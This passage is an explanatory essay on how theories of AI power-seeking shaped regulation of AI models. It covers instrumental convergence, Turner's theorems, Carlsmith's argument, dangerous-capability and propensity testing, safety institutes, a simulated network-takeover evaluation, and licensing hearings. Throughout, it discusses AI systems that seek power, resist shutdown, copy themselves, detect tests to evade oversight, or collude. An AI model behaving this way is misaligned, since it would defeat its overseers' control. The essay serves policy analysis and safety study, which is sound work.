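# How agent-centred views of AI risk shaped the regulation of AI models

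## What the agent-centred view says and where a rule can attach

The agent-centred view of AI risk is that the main danger of advanced artificial intelligence is a capable system that may pursue goals against human intentions. Computer scientists and philosophers developed this view in the 2000s and 2010s, before any legislature had tried to regulate such systems. Since 2023, lawmakers and officials in the European Union and the United States have written or proposed legal duties that attach to a trained AI model, regardless of its later use. These model-level rules include compute thresholds (duties that apply when training uses more than a set amount of computation), licensing proposals and tests before release.

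Some of the people who pressed for these rules held the agent-centred view. It is harder to say how far the view produced the rules, because other motives lead to much the same law. Legislators also feared criminals and terrorists, wanted to hold suppliers responsible for what they pass down the supply chain, and needed something officials could measure.

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training is an automatic procedure that adjusts these numbers, using enormous quantities of text and other data, until the program built on them performs well. Engineers choose the data and the procedure but do not write the resulting abilities line by line, so developers can be surprised by what their own models do.

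### From goals to power

The classic example is a chess robot. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro claimed that such a robot will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources unless its makers design it very carefully. It doesn't need a built-in survival instinct to do this. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, and a robot can't win games while unplugged, so plans that end with it unplugged score badly. Plans that gather energy, matter and computing time score well because these resources help with chess and nearly everything else. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) calls these tendencies "drives" and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves open the possibility of preventing them through good design.

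In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom split the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine need not be wise or kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with a wide range of final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones: staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged, improving their own thinking, and acquiring better technology and more resources. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for these goals, pointing out that people file tax returns to keep out of trouble without feeling a drive to do it. He also allowed that an agent with powerful rivals, or without the technology to use raw materials, may find that the drawbacks of acquiring more resources outweigh the benefits. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*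 brought the theses to a much wider public, and the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes it for the contention that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe".

Sceptics replied that all this projects human psychology onto software. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to find out whether the tendency needs any psychology at all. They worked with Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical setting in which an agent moves among a finite number of states, picks an action in each and collects rewards. They defined the power of a state *s* as

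POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V* is the greatest total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, R(s) is the reward for already being there, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and E takes the average over many possible reward functions. Suppose every state carries a random reward between 0 and 1. A shut-down state, from which the agent can go nowhere, then has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state where the agent can stay, or move once and settle next door, has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

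The proof that most reward functions favour staying switched on starts with a reward function that makes shutdown the best choice. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can reach only by staying on makes staying on the best choice. Every reward function that favours shutdown can therefore be matched with one that favours staying on, and where staying on opens several such states, more reward functions favour staying on than shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate the result with Pac-Man, where the optimal player avoids immediate death under most reward functions, including ones that look nothing like the game's real score.

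This rebuts the charge of anthropomorphism, but only under idealised conditions. The theorems concern optimal policies (a policy is a rule for choosing actions) in finite settings that the agent observes completely, and trained systems are rarely optimal. The proof also counts every reshuffled reward function equally, whereas real developers try to pick good rewards. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent systems will seek power.

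*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives the fullest statement of the agent-centred view as an argument that can be checked premise by premise. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The argument concerns events before 2070, and each premise assumes the earlier ones.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power (science, strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans.
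2. Developers have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Building ones that would never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause damage of more than $1 trillion.
5. Some of this grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
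6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the probability that all the premises hold at roughly 5 per cent, called the figure highly unstable, and raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. The first premise is much narrower than Omohundro's claim. It excludes AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, because AlphaGo models only the Go board, which contains no off switch to defend. Carlsmith thinks the systems that do qualify differ from ordinary technological hazards such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up, because a system that sought power would actively work against the people trying to contain it.

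### From a dangerous agent to a rule about models

Carlsmith expressly leaves aside what anyone should do about the risk, and a theorem about Pac-Man does not establish what a parliament should regulate. Justifying a legal duty on models from the agent-centred view requires several more claims, some much better supported than others.

The agent-centred view begins with the idea that danger comes from capability combined with tendency. A system inclined to break into a bank but unable to write working code is harmless, and a system that is excellent at hacking but has no inclination to hack does nothing until somebody asks. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) bases its testing proposal on these two factors. This account of rogue agents is hard to fault, but it is incomplete as an account of AI risk in general, and the paper sets aside harms that depend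 mainly on how a system interacts with social, political and economic forces.

The next claim is that training largely fixes a model's skills and habits. This is partly right, since a model learns both in training and a customer who opens a chat window does not change its weights. But developers retrain models after release, and customers connect them to tools, databases and other models. A model that cannot send email, for example, gains that ability when someone connects it to an inbox. How much training fixes therefore depends on engineering facts that change from year to year.

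If the danger is set in training, the model carries it into every setting, and a rule for hospitals or a rule for banks would each cover only part of it. Bostrom's own reasoning complicates this. He imagines a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It cooperates with people as long as cooperation yields more decimals, and turns on them when it expects to do better without them, so its behaviour depends on the situation even though its goal stays the same. That is a reason to look inside the model as well as at its record in one workplace, but equally a reason to doubt tests, which sample behaviour in just one more situation. Tests are more doubtful still if a system can tell the situations apart. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists among its preconditions that some systems will know whether they are in training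 or deployment.

The agent-centred view differs most from related views in claiming that harm could occur before release. A drug kept in the laboratory doesn't harm patients, but a system that pursues its own goals can already act while its developer trains it or staff use it internally, provided it has some connection to the outside world. Carlsmith's fourth premise, as worded, concerns deployed systems, so this claim goes further than his argument. The claim's strength depends on how much access developers give their unreleased systems and how well they monitor them.

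The conclusion is that the law should regulate the model during development. This is the most contestable claim because it proposes a remedy, while the earlier claims only describe a hazard. Someone could accept all the earlier claims and still prefer to regulate the company's security, internal controls and liability when something goes wrong. Someone else could hold that tests are too immature for the law to rely on. The agent-centred view gives a reason to intervene early, but it does not by itself settle what the law should regulate.

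### Drexler's alternative

K. Eric Drexler rejected the starting point. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Bostrom also worked, proposed that advanced AI would come as a growing collection of services. Each would perform a task, such as translation, engineering design or the development of new services. Together they would amount to general intelligence without a single mind at the centre. Drexler does not deny that people will build agents, but he said in a conference talk that "agents are not central, they are products" (Effective Altruism, *Reframing Superintelligence*, 2018).

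Drexler's favourite example is translation. A superhuman translator may need very broad knowledge of the world, but its job is finished when it returns the text. Drexler accepts that a wide range of goals would produce the intermediate goals on Bostrom's list, but he denies that all goals would, or that every intelligent system pursues goals in the relevant sense. He also argues from Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis that if any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence, a small, bounded goal can be combined with a very high one. Bostrom had anticipated a version of this argument. He observed that a machine told to make 32 paperclips might count them, count them again, and gather resources for further checks for as long as checking had no downside for it. This reply works for a machine that maximises the probability of success without limit, but Drexler and Bostrom disagree about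 whether developers need to build such machines.

Carlsmith grants that many tasks need no planning agent, that specialised systems have economic advantages, and that planners with strategic understanding may matter little. But he argues that such planners are useful, and that the cheapest way to train a capable system may produce one anyway. He adds that many components that are not planners could together form one. This possibility weakens any assurance that a set of services is safe because each service is.

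In Drexler's view, risk depends on how AI services are arranged, including which services connect to each other, what information and resources they have, and who controls them. He expects many risks, including services that empower bad actors or help someone build a dangerous agent. A law based on this view would focus on deployment and the boundaries between systems, and certifying a single model would matter little. The law could still apply before a model's release, because a laboratory that automates its own research is also an arrangement of services.

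### Model, use or developer

A model cannot owe a legal duty, so every scheme places the duty on a person or company. The schemes differ in what triggers the duty, and cars provide a familiar example of each kind of trigger.

| Where the rule attaches | Everyday example | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An authority must approve a new car design before dealers sell it, wherever buyers mean to drive | A developer must test every model above a set size, even one that only suggests recipes |
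| Use | A driver needs a taxi licence to carry paying passengers, and none to drive the same car to the shops | An employer must check software for bias if it screens job applicants, whether the software is simple or advanced |
| Developer | An emissions limit applies to a large carmaker's whole fleet, with exemptions for small makers | A company that spends heavily on AI research must publish a safety policy covering all its work |

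Sectoral regulation closely resembles the use-based rule. Under it, the existing authority for medicines, aviation or banking oversees AI in its own field. Statutes can also combine triggers, for instance by covering only the largest models of large companies.

A model-level rule has to define which models it covers, and lawmakers have mostly used training compute to do so. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One floating-point operation is a single calculation on numbers with a decimal point, such as 3.7 × 0.52. FLOP measures an amount of work, while the similar-looking FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip. Since 2023, laws and orders have used thresholds such as 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. A developer can estimate the total before training begins from the planned size of the model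 and the quantity of data, and an official can check it without running the model.

Compute is a rough guide to a model's capability, because models trained with more of it have generally been able to do more, but it does not indicate the model's tendencies. A compute threshold therefore addresses only one of the two concerns of the agent-centred view: capability, which also worries people who have never thought about machine goals.

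### Misuse, loss of control and the evidence of influence

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, as when a fraudster has a model write convincing letters or a terrorist asks it how to culture a pathogen. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down a system, and it can happen without anyone intending harm. Both can involve the same capabilities. A model that finds weaknesses in computer networks is dangerous if a criminal uses it, and also if it acts unprompted.

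This overlap is the main obstacle to tracing the agent-centred view's influence. Much of the argument for model-level rules still applies if the danger comes from a malicious user rather than the model's own tendencies. Training still creates the dangerous skill, every copy of the model has it, and it may be too late to withdraw the model once it is public. A duty to protect a model's weights from copying also guards against both spies and a system that tries to copy itself elsewhere.

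Three kinds of evidence bear on whether the agent-centred view shaped a given rule. One is wording that the rule shares with agent-centred writing, such as a reference to a model that evades human control or resists shutdown. Such wording suggests what the drafter had read. But the drafter may have copied it from another bill, or included it to satisfy one member of a coalition while the law's operative provisions came from elsewhere. It may also appear only in a definition that triggers no duty.

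Another kind of evidence is that the same researchers, funders or advocacy groups were behind both the literature and the law. This shows that they had access to lawmakers and probably that they meant to influence the law. But it doesn't show which of their concerns shaped it, because people who worry about runaway systems commonly worry about bioweapons too. Shevlane and colleagues, for example, wrote about misuse and misalignment in a single paper. A bill's final text may also owe more to the people who amended it than to its sponsor.

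One can also ask whether a rule's duties make sense only if the risk lies in the model. A requirement to test for hidden goals is hard to explain otherwise. A requirement to be able to switch a system off is weaker evidence, because factory machines also have emergency stops and no one thinks they have goals. Testing before sale is likewise routine for medicines and aircraft. Even when a duty does depend on the risk lying in the model, it may require only that the model have a dangerous skill, in which case the concern is again misuse.

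Agreement among all three is stronger evidence than any one alone, especially if the drafters explained at the time why they wanted a provision and the idea appeared in the literature before it appeared in the bill. The most useful check is to ask whether legislators who feared only misuse, or wanted only a convenient threshold, would have written the same clause.

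## Testing models for dangerous capabilities before release

By 2023 the agent-centred view had theorems and numbered premises, but even a regulator who accepted them all could not use them to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. In May of that year, Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities. The paper's 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers, and from several universities and research institutes. These included the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluations team had already tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could spread by themselves, before either model's wider release. Few other tests at the time addressed harm on the scale the paper describes: tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or an upheaval as grave as war between states.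 The paper also includes the disempowerment of governments and publics, for which it cites Carlsmith.

### Capability and propensity

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. For example, an examiner might tell the model to break into a practice network. A propensity evaluation, which Shevlane and colleagues call an alignment evaluation, tests whether the model tends to use its capabilities harmfully. Here the examiner might give the model a dull office task, leave a password in plain sight and see whether the model uses it.

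The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, without claiming that the list is complete.

| Capability | What a model that has it can do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find weaknesses in software and networks, write code that exploits them, and avoid detection once inside |
| Deception | Make people believe false statements, and keep track of what to withhold so that the deception lasts |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shift people's beliefs, and get them to do things they otherwise would not |
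| Political strategy | Plan how to gain and use influence among many political actors |
| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons, or help to build new ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Carry out plans with many dependent steps, and adapt them when something goes wrong |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, or adapt existing ones to perform better at dangerous tasks |
| Situational awareness | Know that it is a model, and tell training, testing and deployment apart |
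| Self-proliferation | Break out of its environment, earn money and rent computers on which to run other AI systems |

Most of these capabilities would worry anyone who fears criminals or hostile states. Situational awareness is the exception. A terrorist gains little from a model that can tell whether it is in training, and the paper includes this skill because it would help a misaligned system (one that behaves in ways its developers did not intend) evade oversight. Self-proliferation is harder to classify. It recalls Omohundro's chess robot copying itself onto other machines, but a malicious person could also release such a model on purpose, as people have done with computer worms.

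The agent-centred view is clearest in the propensity tests the paper recommends. Testers should check whether the model pursues long-term goals that neither its developer nor its user supplied, whether it seeks power, whether it resists being shut down, and whether anyone can induce it to collude with other AI systems against people. The paper cites Turner and colleagues on power-seeking and two 2016 papers on shutdown, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and by Orseau and Armstrong. Only one item on the list, whether the model resists malicious users who want its dangerous skills, is about misuse, and someone worried only about misuse would probably have left out the others.

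Shevlane and colleagues then give a rule of thumb that connects the two kinds of test. A developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, *assuming* misuse, misalignment or both. Because the rule assumes misuse or misalignment, a regulator can act on capability tests alone, without settling whether machines will ever have goals of their own. An official who dismisses the risk of rogue AI and one who worries about it would put the same model in the same category. They would disagree only about what the developer must do next. Shevlane and colleagues call for strong controls against misuse and strong assurance, from propensity tests, that the model will behave as intended, and the sceptical official could drop the demand for assurance and keep the rest.

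There is also a practical reason for this, since Shevlane and colleagues expect propensity tests to be the hardest to build. A chatbot's statement that it has no objection to being shut down is no evidence of what it would do if it could prevent the shutdown. Testers therefore need to observe the model in many varied settings, including staged opportunities to misbehave, and will eventually need some way to inspect its internal workings. Models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

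When the paper appeared, the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, and the draft concentrated on a list of "high-risk" applications. Shevlane and colleagues object that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could pose risks even in a setting that seems harmless. A shop's customer-service chatbot would not be listed as a high-risk use, but if the underlying model can find holes in computer networks, a customer who persuades it to ignore its instructions can use that skill. The paper recommends that regulators assess the model as well as the setting, but it provides tools only for assessing the model.

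The paper sets aside social and economic harms, which it calls structural risks, because their causes lie largely outside the model and testing the model reveals little about them. It also leaves out harm from plain incompetence, for which accuracy tests already exist. Both exclusions are reasonable in a paper about testing, but they become a problem if a legislature assumes that tests can detect every risk, since a model's score would never reflect mass unemployment, for example.

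### From a test result to a decision

The workflow in the paper begins before training. A developer tests smaller or earlier models, tries to forecast what the planned model will be able to do, and then repeats the tests at intervals during training. If the results are worrying, the developer can study the cause, change the data or the method, or settle for a weaker model. Sufficiently bad results should delay or pause the run. Before release, the developer's own staff, outside researchers and independent auditors all test the model. The developer uses their findings in deciding whether to release it and with what safeguards. Release should be gradual, and testing should continue afterwards, because users discover new applications and developers keep changing their models.

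Two suggestions by Shevlane and colleagues follow directly from the idea that a model could do harm before anyone sells it. They suggest that a model may need testing even before internal use, for instance where a company's engineers rely on a model that could insert subtle flaws into their code. They also list the model itself as a possible source of attack in their security advice, alongside spies and disloyal staff.

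The paper leaves most decisions to the developer, but it recommends that policymakers require outside audits of highly capable models. It also suggests that a mature system could require approval from an auditor or regulator for risky training runs. Licensing proposals later in 2023 would have made such approval a condition of doing business, and the EU AI Act eventually required evaluation of the most capable general-purpose models.

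Tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability more reliably than they can show that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a network during a test is clearly able to do so, but one that fails might have succeeded if the tester had used a better method. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had been in use for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step raised its performance considerably. This limitation affects any law that depends on tests, because permission to release a model rests on the less reliable finding that it is safe.

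Developers can also game a pass mark by training a model on the tests, so that it scores well even if it is dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only during tests. Honest developers have a milder version of the problem, because if they discard every training method whose models fail, they may over time favour methods whose models merely look safe.

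### Institutes, pledges and company frameworks

Governments took up testing within six months. On 2 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government announced that a task force it had set up four months earlier would become a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, to test new frontier models before and after release (*Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). Several companies at the summit agreed to government evaluations, according to the trade association techUK (2024), and the institute was to choose models by their estimated danger to national security and society, whether or not the developer had released them openly. In its third progress report, the institute said it had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before release.

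The institute had no power to stop a release. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* describes it as a body that neither regulates nor makes policy, and that works on four areas: misuse, effects on society, the safety and security of systems, and loss of control. Agent-centred concerns were therefore part of the institute's remit from the start, alongside other risks.

How they got there is disputed. Roel Dobbe, a safety researcher at Delft University of Technology, blamed money. In AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he cited Politico's reporting on policy fellows in the British and American governments who promoted an existential-risk agenda, and whose billionaire backers mostly belonged to the effective altruism movement, which has long funded work on catastrophic risks. The reporting is evidence that the fellows had access to government,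 but it doesn't establish that ministers would have gone without a testing institute if the fellows hadn't been there. A government worried about cyberattacks and bioweapons had reason enough to want one.

In May 2024, at the follow-up summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy database AGORA. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, to assess its frontier models before deployment and, where appropriate, during training, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. These steps match the workflow of Shevlane and colleagues, but each company sets its own thresholds and nobody can enforce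 the promise. The pledge refers to "foreseeable use and misuse" but does not mention loss of control. Separately, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, including models that help people with biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*.

Agent-centred language is much easier to find in the companies' own frameworks. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares two of them. Google DeepMind, where ten of the 2023 testing paper's authors worked, set critical capability levels in four fields: biosecurity, cybersecurity, the automation of AI research, and autonomy. A model reaches the autonomy level if it can acquire resources to run additional copies of itself. Omohundro predicted almost exactly this behaviour in 2008, sixteen years before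 DeepMind made it a threshold. OpenAI's framework covers cyberattacks, persuasion, weapons of mass destruction and "model autonomy", which ranges from a model that helps malicious users evade control to one that evades it unaided. Fear of misuse could explain most of the other categories, but it is hard to see why a company that feared only misuse would have written either autonomy clause.

The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute in late 2023, inside the federal standards agency. In 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both governments continued testing models after dropping the word "safety" from the names, which suggests that, at least by then, testing did not depend on officials who held the agent-centred view.

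### What one test measures

Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested how well it could break into computers. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two types of exercise. One is "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

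Because puzzles test skills one at a time and a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across many machines, the institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Each model had several attempts and could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 came second, with an average of 16.

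The test conditions favoured the attacker. The network had no staff defending it and lacked much of the usual defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for triggering alarms. The model also started with access to the network, which a real intruder has to obtain. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, and that nobody can yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model never completed a second simulation, of an industrial site, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result reveals little about its skill with industrial equipment.

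The AI Security Institute then tested a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, part of the improvement could be luck, but the institute concluded that later iterations of a model can change the estimate of what it can do. A rule that requires a test before release therefore has to specify which version the developer must test and how large a change requires a new test. The score also depends partly on how much computing the tester was willing to pay for, because performance was still improving when the tokens ran out.

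The institute had also explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack. The Last Ones therefore tested only the model's capability, and the result does not show whether the model would attack a network without being told to.

### Whether safety is a property of a model

Two years before that test, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that people expect the wrong thing from such exercises. They wrote that almost everyone in the field assumes a model is safe or unsafe in itself. They think this assumption explains why companies attack their own models before release to find faults (a practice called red teaming), and why policymakers look for the amount of training compute at which models become dangerous. They think policymakers settled on 10^26 operations "rather arbitrarily". In their view, safety depends mostly on the setting,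 and with a few exceptions nobody can sensibly ask whether a model is safe without specifying one.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is phishing, in which a fraudster's email lures the recipient into opening a harmful link. Language models write persuasive phishing emails, as the two confirmed in small tests. But the email may be just a polite reminder about a deadline. The web page behind the link makes it criminal, and the model is never shown that page, so a developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write emails at all.

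Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about bioweapons. Most of what an attacker would ask a model is ordinary synthetic biology, and the information is on the internet anyway. The hard parts are getting the materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. They conclude that defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, belong mainly outside the model. They also think account monitoring by companies is promising, because an analyst who reviews hundreds of requests has far more evidence than a model judging a single one. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) addresses the same problem by proposing to verify who the user is, so that a model could answer a sensitive question from someone with a confirmed institutional affiliation and refuse it from others. Neither account monitoring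 nor user verification helps once a developer has published the model's weights, because anyone can then run a private copy.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their essay is mainly about misuse, and that its argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. This limit deserves more attention than they give it. The phishing example supports their argument because the model has no information about the user's purpose. In the agent-centred scenario, no user needs to have a bad purpose, and whether the system has developed one is at least partly a fact about the model. The essay is therefore a strong objection to relying on model tests to stop fraudsters, but it barely weakens the case for propensity tests. Loss of control still depends on more than the model. The first lesson of *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay by someone who modelled loss of control at the British institute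 in 2024, is that safety is a property of systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor also see a use for capability tests. They want red teaming to give early warning of new things attackers can do, such as using a model to automate a whole chain of hacking steps. They want third parties to run it, because a company that builds a powerful attack tool from its own product has to admit that the product can be used for attacks. The Last Ones comes close to what they asked for, but they object to treating a good result as proof that a model is safe.

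The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the wider system or its setting, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either kind altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded part of this by accepting that a model should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material whoever asks, because such material is harmful in every setting. They at first made the same exception for sexual images of people who have not consented, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model has no means of verifying consent. They still thought it worthwhile for developers to make models refuse all nude images, since the public would lose much less than if models refused to write emails. O'Keefe recommends this kind of judgement about what a safeguard would take away from the public, and it is more useful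 to a legislator than the metaphysical question of where safety resides.

Safety engineers have an older objection to judging a component by itself. Dobbe called a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron, arguing that software becomes unsafe when it can do so many things that nobody can specify what it should and should not do. He expected certification to fail as it had at the Peanut Corporation of America, whose chief executive kept having contaminated peanuts retested until the result came back negative. A government institute with its own access to the model gives developers less opportunity to do the same, but it doesn't solve the specification problem.

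McDermid and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, are more conciliatory. They call the assessment of a general model's capabilities "upstream" safety and the assessment of a product in its place of use "downstream" safety. The same humanoid robot needs limits on its force in a care home, where frail people may move unpredictably, and a reliable off switch in a factory, where the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff. Downstream engineers may aim for fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Upstream testers report that tricks for getting round a model's safeguards succeed in tens of per cent of attempts, and McDermid and colleagues argue that nobody can judge whether this is acceptable without knowing how the model will be used. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a hospital tool for predicting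 sepsis that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

The engineers propose dividing the work between sector authorities and a national AI regulator. A maritime authority, for example, would oversee AI that plans ships' voyages, and would have neither the powers nor the staff to look beyond shipping. The national regulator would handle direct uses of general models, such as attempts to sway an election, and failures that cut across sectors, such as the booking systems for every form of transport breaking down at once. It would also share what it knew about the models with the other authorities. This arrangement is sensible, and it gives model testing a larger role than the engineers' starting point would suggest. Theft of model weights and systems that evade control don't belong to any sector, and a national regulator responsible for them would have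 to examine the model.

### A trial with 153 novices

For years people argued about AI and bioweapons with very little laboratory evidence. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The judges did not know who had used a model.

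The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users.

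Safety filters can't explain this result, because they were off. Models that outscore experts on written biology tests gave novices little help in finishing the work, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted. The trial also followed their recommendation to use the internet as the baseline, so it measured what the models added.

Still, the clearest sign of help came in growing human cells, which Narayanan and Kapoor had singled out as one of the hard parts. In the group with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a gap just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant. The group with models also finished this task about six days sooner. Across the later four tasks, a larger share of that group than of the others completed 21 of the 22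 steps the researchers tracked.

The trial was also too small for the success rates it found. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to complete the central tasks. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a model multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. A policymaker can fairly conclude that these models did not turn beginners into virologists, but not that they had no effect. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, because models, tools and users' skills have all improved since the summer of 2025.

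The trial is therefore evidence against treating a high score on a biology exam as proof that a model is dangerous in a beginner's hands. It doesn't show that model tests overstate every danger. The gap between exam and laboratory results probably exists partly because novices don't know what to ask or when an answer is wrong, whereas Mythos Preview worked without a novice in the simulated network attack. That test differed from a real attack because it had no defenders. The biology trial is relevant to misuse by unskilled people and only slightly relevant to what a system might do by itself, although a system trying to make a virus would, for now, still need a person to do the laboratory work.

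## The 2023 proposals to license frontier models

Licensing forbids a company to develop or release a model without prior permission. It would therefore let a government stop a release, a power that Britain's AI Safety Institute lacked even though it could test models. The idea reached the US Congress on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above an unspecified threshold of capability (Altman 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). He also wanted companies and outsiders to test such models before release.

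### The hearing of May 2023

The agent-centred view came up early in the questioning, but the senators soon moved on. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman may have meant the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own "biggest nightmare", and Altman answered about jobs. He added that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, was "a tool, not a creature". According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear. Altman replied that the industry might cause significant harm to the world, and that this could happen in many ways.

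When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write, Altman proposed an agency that would license work above a certain scale of capability and could take the licence away. As an example of what to test for, he gave a model that copies itself and escapes onto other machines, which is close to Omohundro's chess robot. Other exchanges concerned people misusing the technology. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked whether campaigns or foreign actors could use language models to work out how to sway voters, and Altman called this kind of manipulation one of his greatest concerns.

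Marcus also wanted outside scientists to examine models before release, in something like a clinical trial. He described a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment. His reasons had little to do with machines that pursue goals, and he thought human-level AI might be fifty years away. Support for checks before release therefore came from a sceptic as well as from people who expected superintelligence.

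The law firm Pillsbury lists Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and Republican Lindsey Graham among the senators who supported a new federal AI agency at the hearing. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

Six days later Altman and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*, a short essay proposing an international authority for projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. They modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They cited existential risk as a reason to act in advance, so the agent-centred view is much more visible in the essay than in the written testimony. They also wanted companies and open-source projects below the threshold to be free of licences and audits.

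### Three problems with frontier models

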